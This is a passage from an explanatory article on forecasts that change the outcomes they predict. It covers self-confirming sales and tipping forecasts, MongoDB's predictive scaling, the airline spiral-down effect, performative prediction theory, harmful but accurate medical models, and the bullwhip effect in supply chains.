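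If a company weights departments' forecasts by their past accuracy, the sales department may earn more weight for its influence over sales than for its judgment. It can make its forecast come true by discounting, which finance can't do. Oliva and Watson conclude more generally that a new system designed to remove biases will create new ones.

Incentives don't fully determine how departments plan, however. A later case study, *Cross-functional alignment in supply chain planning* (Oliva and Watson, 2011), found departments planning together successfully even though their formal incentives didn't support it. Protzner found that departments negotiate over the forecast and that senior staff overrule junior colleagues from other departments, according to a summary by RSM (2016), the Rotterdam business school.

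### The waiter who predicts tips

A company can confirm its forecasts by putting its effort where they are high. The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously. He gives those customers better service. If better service earns bigger tips, the tips confirm his predictions.

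Suppose every customer tips 20% for good service and 10% for poor service, so no customer is more generous than another. A waiter who chose whom to serve well by the color of their shoes would still collect 20% from those customers and 10% from everyone else. Each evening would make him more confident in his ability to judge customers, although the tips would be no evidence of it.

He could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his judgment is sound, the experiment will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood this trade-off would necessarily choose to run the experiment.

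The example works only if the waiter's behavior affects tips. *My CQ Articles on Tipping* (2016) reports that any of fourteen behaviors can increase a server's tips, though it also advises managers to stop using tips to measure servers' performance.

Einhorn and Hogarth published a formal model of the wider problem in 1978. It covers judgments that lead to action, such as hiring, where an employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. The outcomes the employer does see depend on more than the quality of the judgment, including how many applicants are suitable, how selective the employer is, and how the job itself affects the people hired. They showed that people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

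If a retailer puts the products with the highest forecasts on the table by the door, strong sales may mean that the forecasts were good, or only that products sell well from that table.

### When added capacity removes the predicted spike

Companies that plan server capacity also have to deal with self-negating forecasts. MongoDB (2026), a database company, describes this problem in Atlas, its cloud service for running customers' databases. Moving a database to larger servers takes several minutes, so the company wanted to predict when load would rise and move the database beforehand. But if the system forecasts processor use from recent processor use and adds capacity when it predicts a spike, the spike never appears. MongoDB calls this a "circular dependency".

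In one of its illustrations, a database will use 90% of its processing capacity in 20 minutes if it stays on its current servers, or 60% if it moves to larger ones. Suppose the system forecasts 90% and moves the database. Usage is then 60%, so an ordinary accuracy check would show that the forecast was 30 points too high, even though it was right about what would have happened without the move. A model retrained on this record might forecast 60% next time, so the system would leave the database where it was and it would overload.

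If no spike had been coming, the processors would also have been lightly used after the move, so their usage alone can't show whether the company prevented an overload or acted on a false alarm. A call center has the same problem when it brings in extra staff for an afternoon it expects to be busy and then sees short queues.

MongoDB addressed this by forecasting customer activity, such as queries per second, which normally doesn't depend on server size. A separate model, trained on 25 million past observations, estimated how busy each size of server would be under that load. Engineers can compare the forecast number of queries with the actual number even if they changed the servers in the meantime. This mattered for the 2023 prototype because it used its longer-range forecasts only when their recent errors had been small. If the engineers had measured those errors in processor use, every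 spike they prevented would have counted as a forecast error.

The separation isn't perfect. MongoDB acknowledges that an overloaded server holds back customers' queries, so the recorded number may be too low, just as sales understate demand during a stockout. The model that converted queries into processor use had an error below 7% for about 45% of databases, and MongoDB excluded the worst 13% from predictive scaling. When the company tested the prototype on past data, it estimated savings of 9 cents an hour for the average database. In November 2025 it began rolling out a rewritten version that uses forecasts only to add capacity. An older system that responds to actual load still decides when to reduce capacity.

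### Records that still show the error

The coat chain's forecast score was perfect, but its accounts contained evidence of the error. It sold coats for an average of $42.50 instead of $50, and markdowns totaled $7,500. Gross margin was 29% of revenue, compared with 40% if the chain had ordered 700 coats. If some coats had remained unsold even at $25, it would also have had a write-off, an accounting entry for stock that has lost its value. A cloud operator could find similar evidence by comparing its bill for extra servers with the number of queries that arrived.

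Forecast reviews often omit these figures, probably because of how companies divide up the work. The usual accuracy scores are based on units sold. The consultancy Bain describes mean absolute percentage error, the average miss as a percentage of actual sales, as a common measure. For the coats, this error is zero whatever price they sold at. Markdowns may come out of a merchandising budget and write-offs may appear in the finance department's books, sometimes months after planners have scored the forecast. Companies are often unclear about who owns the forecast, as RSM notes, so nobody may have the job of combining the numbers.

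Reviewers can also miss a pattern when they explain each result separately. *The Forecast That Forecasts Nothing*, a practitioner's essay from Operator's Margin, discusses sales forecasts deliberately set low enough to beat. It describes meetings where people blame each quarter's miss on a delayed deal or a weak economy and never discuss the consistent bias. Very large surpluses are harder to explain away, as the American retailer Target found with its markdowns in 2022, but a surplus of 300 coats is unlikely to attract attention.

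A poor margin can have causes other than the forecast. Fashion chains plan some markdowns from the start, and a warm winter or a rival's price cut could leave the same surplus after a reasonable forecast. Companies can check a forecast more directly by recording the price it assumes and comparing the forecast with sales at that price. The forecast of 1,000 coats at $50 was 300 too high, and the chain's till records would show this, provided few customers had waited for the sale.

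## Retraining can settle on a wrong forecast with no visible error

The coat chain discounted at the end of the season, but an airline offers its discount fare from the start, so it has to decide in advance how many seats to hold back for passengers who will pay more. If it keeps updating that number based on past sales, it can end up selling almost every seat at the discount fare, with sales figures that seem to justify doing so. Researchers call this the spiral-down effect. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) works out conditions under which it happens. The example below comes from a short conference paper with the same title (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004).

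### Littlewood's rule and the spiral

A flight has 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a discount fare of 0.7. The protection level is the number of seats the airline reserves for full-fare passengers. If the level is 70, the airline sells discount tickets until 70 seats remain, then sells only full-fare tickets. The airline turns away people who would have paid the full fare if the level is too low, and flies with empty seats if it is too high.

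Airlines commonly set the level with Littlewood's rule, published in 1972, which considers one seat at a time, like the newsvendor rule. Selling a seat at the discount fare p₂ brings in p₂ for certain. Holding back the ℓ-th seat brings in the full fare p₁ only if full-fare demand D₁ reaches ℓ. It is worth holding back as long as

p₁ × P(D₁ ≥ ℓ) ≥ p₂.

The airline should therefore protect enough seats that the probability of full-fare demand falling short of that number is 1 − p₂/p₁. Here that probability is 0.3, so the number of protected seats should equal the 30th percentile of full-fare demand.

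The airline in the example believes that about 75 passengers who want only discount tickets book first, followed by about 75 who want only full-fare tickets. The 30th percentile of that full-fare demand is 70, so the airline protects 70 seats for full-fare passengers. There are actually three groups of about 50. The first will pay only the discount fare, the second will pay the full fare but takes a discount ticket if there is one, and the third buys only full-fare tickets. If the airline stops selling discount tickets early, about 100 people will pay the full fare. The 30th percentile of that demand is 95, so the best number of seats to protect is 95.

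Using 70 instead of 95 lowers average revenue only slightly, from about 96 per flight to about 91. The airline loses more by revising its estimate of full-fare demand after each flight, based on the number of full-fare tickets it sold. When it protects fewer seats, flexible passengers buy more of the discount tickets and full-fare sales fall. The airline reads this as lower full-fare demand and protects even fewer seats. When Kleywegt and colleagues simulated the process from a starting level of 100, the protection level fell to zero, the worst possible value. Revenue at that level averages about 71 per flight, a quarter below the best.

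Airlines had traditionally kept the two kinds of passenger apart by attaching conditions, such as booking well in advance, to cheap tickets. Competition from low-cost carriers led them to drop many of these conditions, so more people could pay less than they were willing to. This made the assumption behind Littlewood's rule less accurate. According to Kleywegt and colleagues, some practitioners already knew about the spiral, and other researchers had reproduced it in a simulation in 2001.

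### The same spiral with every customer counted

That flight is almost always full, so censored demand may explain part of the fall. If the airline had started at 70 and counted everyone who wanted a full-fare ticket, including the people it turned away, it would have counted about 100, and the rule would then have raised the protection level to 95.

But counting everyone isn't always enough. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis that explains Cooper and colleagues' results, gives an example that can be checked by hand. A flight has 60 seats and exactly 50 people want to fly, so capacity never cuts off sales. All of them would pay the full fare of 400, but they will buy a ticket for 100 if one is available.

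With these fares, the airline should protect the 75th percentile of full-fare demand, which it estimates from all its past full-fare sales. It starts by protecting all 60 seats, and all 50 passengers pay 400. That puts its demand estimate at 50, so it protects 50 seats on the next flight and offers the other 10 at 100. Ten passengers buy those cheaper tickets, so the airline sells only 40 full-fare tickets.

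| Flights | Seats protected | Sold at 400 | Sold at 100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onward | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

By the end, the airline forecasts no full-fare demand and sells no full-fare tickets. The forecast matches sales exactly, even though every passenger would have paid four times as much.

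Revenue falls because the airline repeatedly updates a wrong model of its customers. Littlewood's rule treats full-fare demand as fixed, when it depends on how many discount tickets are on sale. An airline that updated once and then kept the level at 50 would lose 3,000 a flight instead of 15,000. In the table, the airline has flown four times as many flights in total by the end of each stage as by the end of the stage before, because lower sales figures must make up three-quarters of the history before the 75th percentile moves. Revenue would fall much faster if the airline updated on recent data alone. If it used only its latest flight, revenue would reach 5,000 on the sixth flight.

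The same procedure can also push the protection level up. If more than 60 people want to fly and the airline counts them all, the level rises until every passenger pays the full fare. In Eijken's simulations, a version of a common seat-control method that accounts for passengers switching between fares reduced the spiral but didn't eliminate it. An airline that never protected any seats would have a steady protection level, so steadiness isn't a sufficient goal.

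These are models and simulations, so they show how the spiral can arise but not how much money it has cost real airlines.

### Performative prediction

A retailer's forecasts can follow the same path. Perdomo and colleagues described such loops in general terms in their 2020 work on performative prediction. Let θ be a model's settings, which for a single product may be just one number, the forecast. The distribution map D(θ) gives the probability distribution of the data a company will collect if it uses model θ. In the airline examples, D(θ) changes with θ because each estimate of full-fare demand leads to a different protection level and so to different sales.

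Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealized version of this repeated risk minimization. In each round, the company uses the model θ_t, collects data from D(θ_t), and chooses the model with the smallest average loss on those data as θ_{t+1}. The loss is a score for errors, such as the squared difference between forecast and sales.

A model is stable if it has the smallest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on that data returns the same model, so a company using it will see no reason to change it. A model is optimal if no other model, once in use, would have a smaller loss on the data it produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check, because it requires only the data from the model in use, while checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened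 under every alternative.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin, whose bias depends partly on the prediction, to show that a stable prediction may not be the one with the lowest error. The same mathematics could describe a shopping website where a visitor has a 60% chance of clicking on an item if the site predicts 50%, and each extra point in the prediction adds a fifth of a point to that chance. A prediction of 62.5% is stable because 62.5% of visitors then click. But the average squared error is slightly lower if the site predicts 66.7%, even though only 63.3% of visitors then click, because the higher prediction makes clicks more common and therefore a little easier to predict.

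"Optimal" here means having the smallest recorded error, which may not be what the company wants. In the earlier example with daily demand of 80 or 120, the forecast of 80 is stable and optimal because its recorded error is zero, but the company turns away an average of 20 customers a day.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable point. It depends on three quantities:

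- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. This is because each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is below 1 when ε < γ/β, so repeated retraining brings all starting models toward the same stable point.

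For a forecast of one number scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, meaning that raising the forecast by one unit must move sales by less than one unit. In the 80-or-120 example, ε is 0.5 as long as the forecast is between 80 and 120, so each update halved the distance to 80. Below 80, the company sells every extra unit it orders, so ε is 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. Every forecast from 0 to 80 is stable. A company that started with a forecast of 50 would order 50, sell 50 every day, and never learn that demand was at least 80 every day.

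Retraining may also never settle on a forecast. Suppose a shop runs a promotion whenever it forecasts weekly sales below 500, and it sells 600 with the promotion and 400 without. A forecast of 400 leads to a promotion and sales of 600. If the shop then forecasts 600, it cancels the promotion and sells 400. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the forecast alternates forever. This loop is less dangerous in one respect, because the shop can see every week that its forecast was off by 200.

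Decisions with a cutoff are common, and Farina and Perdomo stress in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that such decisions can leave no single stable model. Even with a smooth response, a stable model may be impractical to find if the feedback is strong. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that the search is computationally hard in the general case, meaning that no fast method is known.

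Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by mixing models. They consider learning methods whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If a company picks at random among all the versions such a method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable however the data respond. In the promotion example, the shop could forecast from the average of all its past weeks. The forecast would settle near 500, and the shop would run the promotion in about half the weeks. The forecast would still miss by about 100 every week, but no single fixed forecast would fit the shop's record noticeably better.

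### Two forecasts with the same record

A stable forecast doesn't show how strongly it influences sales. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes retraining when the average outcome has one part that doesn't depend on the prediction and another that is proportional to it. For a single product this gives

average sales = s + kf,

where f is the forecast, s is the part of sales that the forecast doesn't affect, and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is between −1 and 1, retraining converges to s / (1 − k).

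Suppose two shops give a product more shelf space when its forecast is higher, and both keep enough stock to avoid running out. Shop A's sales average 60 + 0.4f and shop B's average 10 + 0.9f. Both forecasts settle at 100, because 60 / 0.6 and 10 / 0.1 are both 100. If both start at 150, they get there very differently:

| Times retrained | Shop A's forecast | Shop A's average error | Shop B's forecast | Shop B's average error |
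|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 30 | 150 | 5 |
| 1 | 120 | 12 | 145 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 108 | 4.8 | 140.5 | 4.05 |
| Many | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Shop B's first forecast is 50 above the stable point, but its recorded error is only 5 because the shop's response to the high forecast raises sales almost to match it. Shop A comes within one unit of 100 after five rounds of retraining, while Shop B needs 38 rounds, or more than three years of monthly retraining.

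While the forecasts are still changing, each shop can work out its own feedback strength. Shop A's forecast falls by 30 and then by 12, so its feedback strength is 12 / 30 = 0.4. Shop B's falls by 5 and then by 4.5, which gives 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. Hardt proves that, in this model, the calculation works for any three successive forecasts as long as the first two differ. The shop can then calculate s and go to the stable point without further retraining.

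At 100, the forecast no longer changes, so there is no ratio to calculate. Both shops forecast 100, sell 100 on average and record no average error, so neither can tell from its settled record whether a higher forecast would be more profitable. Yet the two shops should make different decisions. Suppose raising the forecast by 10 would mean giving the product extra shelf space that costs $12 a week, and each sale earns $2. Shop A would sell four more units a week and lose $4 overall, while shop B would sell nine more and gain $6.

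Chance variation in sales can also distort the calculation before the forecasts settle. Hardt's result assumes enough data to measure average sales exactly. If chance moves each average by three or four units, shop A can still roughly estimate its feedback strength from changes of 30 and 12. Shop B has more trouble detecting its stronger feedback because it has to compare changes of 5 and 4.5, and chance could produce almost any ratio between them.

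Changes in the outside world cause a similar problem. Suppose a holiday ends after shop A's first retraining, and s falls from 60 to 45. The shop's forecasts will be 150, 120 and 93. The ratio of the changes is 27 / 30 = 0.9, so the shop will appear to have shop B's feedback. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes external shifts in data, such as a hospital's patients growing older, from internal shifts caused by a model's use. Both can happen at once, and sales alone may not be enough to separate them. Hardt shows that if s or k varies over time, consecutive changes in the forecast no longer identify the feedback unless the analyst knows more about how they vary.

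### What a stable signal recovers

Hardt's main conclusion is nevertheless that retraining can recover the direction of what he calls a stable signal, the part of the outcome that is independent of the model, even if that part is small. In his example, display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and item quality for 10%, but after repeated retraining the model eventually ranks items by quality.

If two products have the same feedback strength, k = 0.9, and the part of sales that the forecast doesn't affect, s, is 20 for one and 10 for the other, their forecasts settle at 200 and 100. Each forecast is ten times s, but the ratio between them is right. If k is 1 or more, ordinary retraining makes these forecasts grow without limit. Hardt restores convergence by penalizing large predictions, so that each new forecast is (s + kf) / (1 + δ), where f is the previous forecast and δ is the size of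 the penalty. For positive feedback, this converges whenever k < 1 + δ. Another method is to rescale the forecasts after each round, so that only their relative sizes affect decisions.

This is more useful for a website that ranks videos than for a shop that orders coats, because relative sizes are enough to rank videos but not to decide how many coats to order.

Even the ranking of products may be wrong if feedback strength differs between them. Suppose a shop displays one product on a table by the door whenever its forecast is high, and this product has s = 10 and k = 0.9. Another product has a fixed place at the back, with s = 40 and k = 0.4. The first product's forecast settles at 100 and the second's at about 67, although the second would sell four times as much as the first if forecasts had no effect on sales. Hardt's model allows for such differences, but the stable forecasts then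 need not follow the underlying signal.

The proof also requires every kind of item to keep appearing in the data. The model may change how often each one appears, but it can't remove any completely. Retailers break this condition when they stop stocking a product because of a low forecast.

When stockouts occur, the part of sales that the forecast doesn't affect isn't the same as demand. In the 80-or-120 example, Hardt's formula correctly gives 80 as the stable point, but average demand is 100.

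Suppose a company orders two products with no safety stock. Demand for the first is equally likely to be 20 or 180, an average of 100. Demand for the second is equally likely to be 75 or 85, an average of 80. If both forecasts start at average demand, retraining lowers the first to 20 and the second to 75. The product with the higher average demand ends up with a much lower forecast because its demand varies more. Safety stock would reduce the distortion, but convergence alone is not evidence that a retailer's forecasts are at the right level or rank products in the right order.

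### Medical models that stay accurate while harming patients

A medical prediction can do harm and still score well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients with the best prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors usually die sooner, so the model gives them a poor prognosis and they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it would have helped.

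This example uses invented numbers to show what happens to the model's score. Half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumors, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Before the change, everyone gets radiotherapy and 50% of all patients survive. Afterward, patients with fast-growing tumors no longer get it, and overall survival falls to 40%.

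A common measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hospital has widened the gap between survivors and non-survivors.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Their numerical experiments produced harmful models with higher AUCs even when treatment effects were not extreme. Conversely, the AUC may fall if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC might withdraw a model that is saving lives.

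A calibration check compares predicted probabilities with actual rates. It would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

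Retraining would remove this warning sign. If the hospital refits the model to its new records, the model will predict 20% survival for these patients. They will remain untreated and 20% will survive, so the model will be calibrated and stable. An auditor who looks only at records collected since the change will find nothing wrong.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a related risk with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, it may not notice if the technology later improves enough to help them, because it has no recent results for such patients on ECMO. Similarly, a retailer that drops a product has no recent sales of it to show whether customers' tastes have changed.

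Retailers could see the same rise in ranking accuracy if they moved products with low forecasts to worse positions. But a shop can move a product back for a few weeks at little cost to see what happens, while the hospital in the example can't casually withhold and restore cancer treatment.

### Pilots that make a forecast look better than it is

Companies often test a new forecasting system in a few stores before using it everywhere. This helps only if the other stores respond to its forecasts in the same way. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on a sample that reacts to their predictions, then used on a wider population that may react too. It derives limits on how much worse a model can perform in the population than in the sample. In the worst case, the sample makes the predictions come true while the population does the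 opposite.

Suppose a chain tests a new forecasting system in ten stores, and the system forecasts high sales of a brand of coffee. The ten stores put the coffee at the front and sell as much as forecast, partly because they attract customers from the chain's other branches nearby. Once every branch has the same display, each attracts fewer customers from the others, and average sales fall short of the forecast even though the pilot's sales figures were accurate.

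Rodemann and colleagues use German labor market records from 1975 to 2017 to illustrate their limits on the gap between a model's error in the sample and its error in the population. They consider an employment agency that predicts who is likely to remain unemployed for a long time and sends those people to job training. If the training works, the predictions change the outcomes. The more people the agency assigns to training, the larger the gap can be. This creates a trade-off between using predictions to change outcomes and learning from the results.

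The limits describe the worst case, so a typical gap may be much smaller. Rodemann and colleagues also find that retraining on a sample already affected by predictions can sometimes improve the guarantee. Their theory includes the share of the sample whose behavior changed because of the predictions. A retailer could similarly count the pilot products whose order, price or display changed because of the new forecast. If there were few, the pilot is a reasonable test of how well the system predicts sales when stores are run the old way, but it gives little evidence about what will happen once stores act on its forecasts.

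## Suppliers mistake orders for demand

A retail chain can compare its forecasts with its own sales, but its suppliers often see only its orders, which depend on what the chain expects to sell as well as on what it has sold. A wholesaler that forecasts from those orders is partly forecasting the chain's forecast, and the factory that supplies the wholesaler is a step further from the people who use the product.

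The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more than sales, and to vary more the further up a supply chain they are placed. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, credits the name to executives at Procter & Gamble. The executives noticed that customers bought Pampers diapers at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more. Jay Forrester of MIT had described the mechanism in the late 1950s, according to *The bullwhip effect* by Fransoo and Udenio (2021).

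*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) starts with a shop that doesn't amplify changes in demand. The shop doesn't use past sales to forecast, its supplier never runs out and always takes the same time to deliver, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the purchase price never changes. The shop's best policy is then to restore its stock to the same level every time, so each order equals what it has just sold, and the supplier sees customers' purchases exactly, one period late. Dropping these conditions one at a time gives the paper's four causes of amplification: demand signal processing (updating the forecast from recent sales), rationing games, order batching and price changes.

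### One busy week

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a week. Its forecast is the average of its last five weeks' sales, and each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to two weeks of forecast sales. One week customers buy 110. The forecast rises by 2, so the stock target rises by 4. The shop orders 114 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the shop orders 96.

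The shop's wholesaler forecasts from the shop's orders in the same way, and a distributor forecasts from the wholesaler's. If orders pass up the chain without delay, this is what each company orders:

| Who orders | Right after the busy week | 5 weeks later | 10 weeks later | 15 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 114 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Wholesaler | 119.6 | 88.8 | 101.6 | 100 |
| Distributor | 127.4 | 76.5 | 106.7 | 99.4 |

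Customers buy 10 extra units once. Orders to the factory jump by 27%, fall to nearly 24% below normal, then rise back past normal. Over the whole period, each company orders exactly 10 units more than usual, so none buys too much in total.

The error would be hard to find in anybody's records, because the factory did receive an order for about 127 units. If its planners learn to predict the distributor's orders accurately, their forecasts will score well, but they may still not know that customers' purchases barely changed.

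### How much the swings grow

The example follows a general formula. Let D_t be demand in week t, p the number of weeks in the average, and L the number of weeks of sales that the stock has to cover. The shop's order is last week's sales plus the change in its stock target, which works out as

q_t = (1 + L/p) D_{t−1} − (L/p) D_{t−p−1}.

With L = 2 and p = 5, the shop orders 1.4 times last week's sales minus 0.4 times the sales of six weeks ago. If sales in different weeks are independent and equally variable, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², or

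1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

Here that is 2.12, so the variance of orders is slightly more than double the variance of sales. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical swing in orders is about 46% larger than in sales. Chen, Drezner and colleagues prove that this is a lower bound for a shop that also holds safety stock and keeps recalculating it, because recalculating can add further swings.

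An order placed at the end of week t arrives at the start of week t + L, so L is the delivery time in weeks plus one. A wait of one full week therefore means L = 2, and entering L = 1 by mistake would give 1.48.

Over three such stages without shared customer data, the bounds multiply to give at least 2.12³, or about 9.5. For the shop, wholesaler and distributor in the table, the exact figure is about 13.5. It is higher because a wholesaler that receives a large order tends to receive a small one five weeks later, and the wholesaler's averaging exaggerates both.

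If the shop shares its sales figures and all three companies forecast from them, the lead times add up instead. Putting L = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 into the formula gives 6.28. After the busy week, the distributor would order 122 units, then 88 five weeks later. Sharing the data therefore reduces the amplification a good deal but leaves most of it in place, because each company still adjusts its own stock target whenever the shared forecast changes.

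A longer average would help more. With 20 weeks of sales instead of five, the ratio for one stage falls to 1.22, but the shop needs 20 weeks to take full account of a real change in demand. Average demand never changes in this example, so every adjustment is a response to chance, and a shop that knew this would do best to keep its forecast constant.

Lee and colleagues model a shop where high sales this week make high sales next week more likely, so the shop is right to adjust its orders in response. Its best orders vary more than its sales do, and they vary even more when delivery takes longer. Amplified orders therefore don't prove that a company has forecast badly, but they give its supplier misleading data about demand whether or not it has.

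### Batches and bargains

Most companies don't order every product every day, because each order has a cost and a full truck is cheaper per unit than a half-empty one. Suppose 20 shops each sell an average of 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and each shop orders every fifth day. Their combined sales average 200 units a day, with a standard deviation of about 13. If four shops order each day, the daily orders the supplier receives vary no more than sales do. If each shop picks its day at random, the standard deviation of those orders is about 90. If all the shops pick the same day, it is about 400, because the supplier gets orders for about 1,000 units one day and none on the next four.

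Lee and colleagues say the last pattern is common because many factories run their planning software once a month and salespeople hurry to close deals before a quarter ends. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. This distortion is fairly easy to recognize, though, and the supplier in the example could remove it by looking at five-day totals.

Demand is harder to infer from orders when prices change. A shop that expects its purchase price to fluctuate should buy heavily when the price is low and run down its stock when the price is high. In Lee and colleagues' illustration, the shop raises its stock to 100 units at the low price, then orders nothing for three periods while it sells them. A manufacturer that judged its promotion by orders alone would see a great success followed by a slump, even if shoppers had bought at the same rate throughout.

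### Orders during a shortage

When a manufacturer can't fill every order, it has to ration its stock. Suppose a factory has 100 units, two shops each want 100, and the factory divides the units in proportion to orders. If both shops order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 300 while the other orders 100, the first gets 75. If both order 300, each gets 50 again, but the factory now has orders for 600 units when demand is 200.

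Lee and colleagues call this the rationing game. In their model, orders don't grow without limit because nobody knows in advance how much the factory will make, so a shop that orders 300 might receive all 300. Even so, when a shortage is possible, each shop's best response to the others is to order more than it would if supply were unlimited. A customer that can cancel or return goods for free has much less reason to limit its orders. Lee and colleagues conclude that orders during rationing may have "little or even negative informational value" for the manufacturer.

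A supplier's forecast can distort the supplier's own data. If the supplier forecasts too little demand and builds too little capacity, customers inflate their orders. If it then expands to match those orders, the shortage ends, customers cancel what they never needed, and the supplier has capacity it can't use. Planners will misjudge the original forecast whether they compare it with orders or with sales, because a shortage pushes orders above demand and holds sales below it. In the example, sales are 100, demand is 200 and orders are 600.

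Suppliers can allocate scarce goods by past sales instead of current orders, as General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard did in the 1990s. This removes the reward for inflating an order, but past sales depend on past stock, so a dealer that ran short last year may get too little again this year.

Another remedy is a contract that limits how much buyers can change their orders. Lee and colleagues describe a common form in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may revise the figure by up to 30% four weeks later, and by up to 15% four weeks after that. It must then buy the final quantity. Some buyers will still commit to too much, but they will have to pay for the excess.

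Rationing games are difficult to observe because a company's records rarely show how much it would have ordered without a shortage. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) studied unusually detailed data from a Chinese supermarket chain, covering 73 stores, 3,251 products and 1,370 days. They found that when the stores' common supplier ran low on a product, the stores rushed to build up their own stock, as in a bank run. They estimated that these runs raised the measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. This is direct evidence that rationing games happen in an ordinary grocery business, but it also suggests that they accounted for only a modest part of the amplification there, although these shortages were mild compared with one that lasts for years.

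### The beer game

In 1989, John Sterman of MIT published results from a classroom game that business schools still use. Four players, or four teams, run a supply chain for beer, from the retailer back to the brewery. Each sees only the orders from the neighboring player. Orders going up the chain and beer coming down it both take time to arrive, and the players may not talk to each other. In Sterman's version, customers' orders rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there. The players' orders swung far more than that, and the swings grew toward the brewery.

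Sterman's explanation was that players forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player is 10 cases short and a delivery takes four weeks. Ordering 10 extra cases once would fix the shortage. But the shelf is still 10 cases short in each of the next three weeks, and a player who looks only at the shelf orders 10 more each time. Eventually 40 extra cases arrive and the player stops ordering, which the next player up the chain sees as a collapse in demand. Fransoo and Udenio describe this result as very robust, with many successful replications.

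Afterwards, most players believed that customers' orders had gone up and down. This was a natural conclusion, because each player had a record of fluctuating orders and could not tell that the other players had caused the fluctuation, partly by responding to shortages further up the chain.

Lee and colleagues accept that players overlook outstanding orders, but suggest that much of the amplification could be rational, because players who don't know the pattern of demand have good reason to treat a rise in orders as a sign of more to come. If people misjudge delays, companies should train them. If sensible people also amplify orders, companies will gain more by sharing sales data, shortening delivery times and changing contracts. The evidence supports both explanations. Forgetting 30 cases of beer is a mistake, but the shop in the table forgot nothing and still amplified its customers' purchases.

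### Smaller effects in company accounts

Measurements across whole economies have found that orders distort demand much less than the formula and the game might suggest. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 4,689 public American companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers at about two-thirds of them. The extra variability averaged 15.8% of the variability of demand, compared with the 112% that a ratio of 2.12 would mean, and for the median company it was 6.7%.

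The effect also varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation nearly three times the average, and about a third of companies showed no amplification. Bray and Mendelson therefore warn against generalizing from case studies, which tend to feature companies with a problem. The average effect was a third smaller in 1995–2008 than in the two decades before. This may reflect better information and faster deliveries, but comparing two periods can't show the cause.

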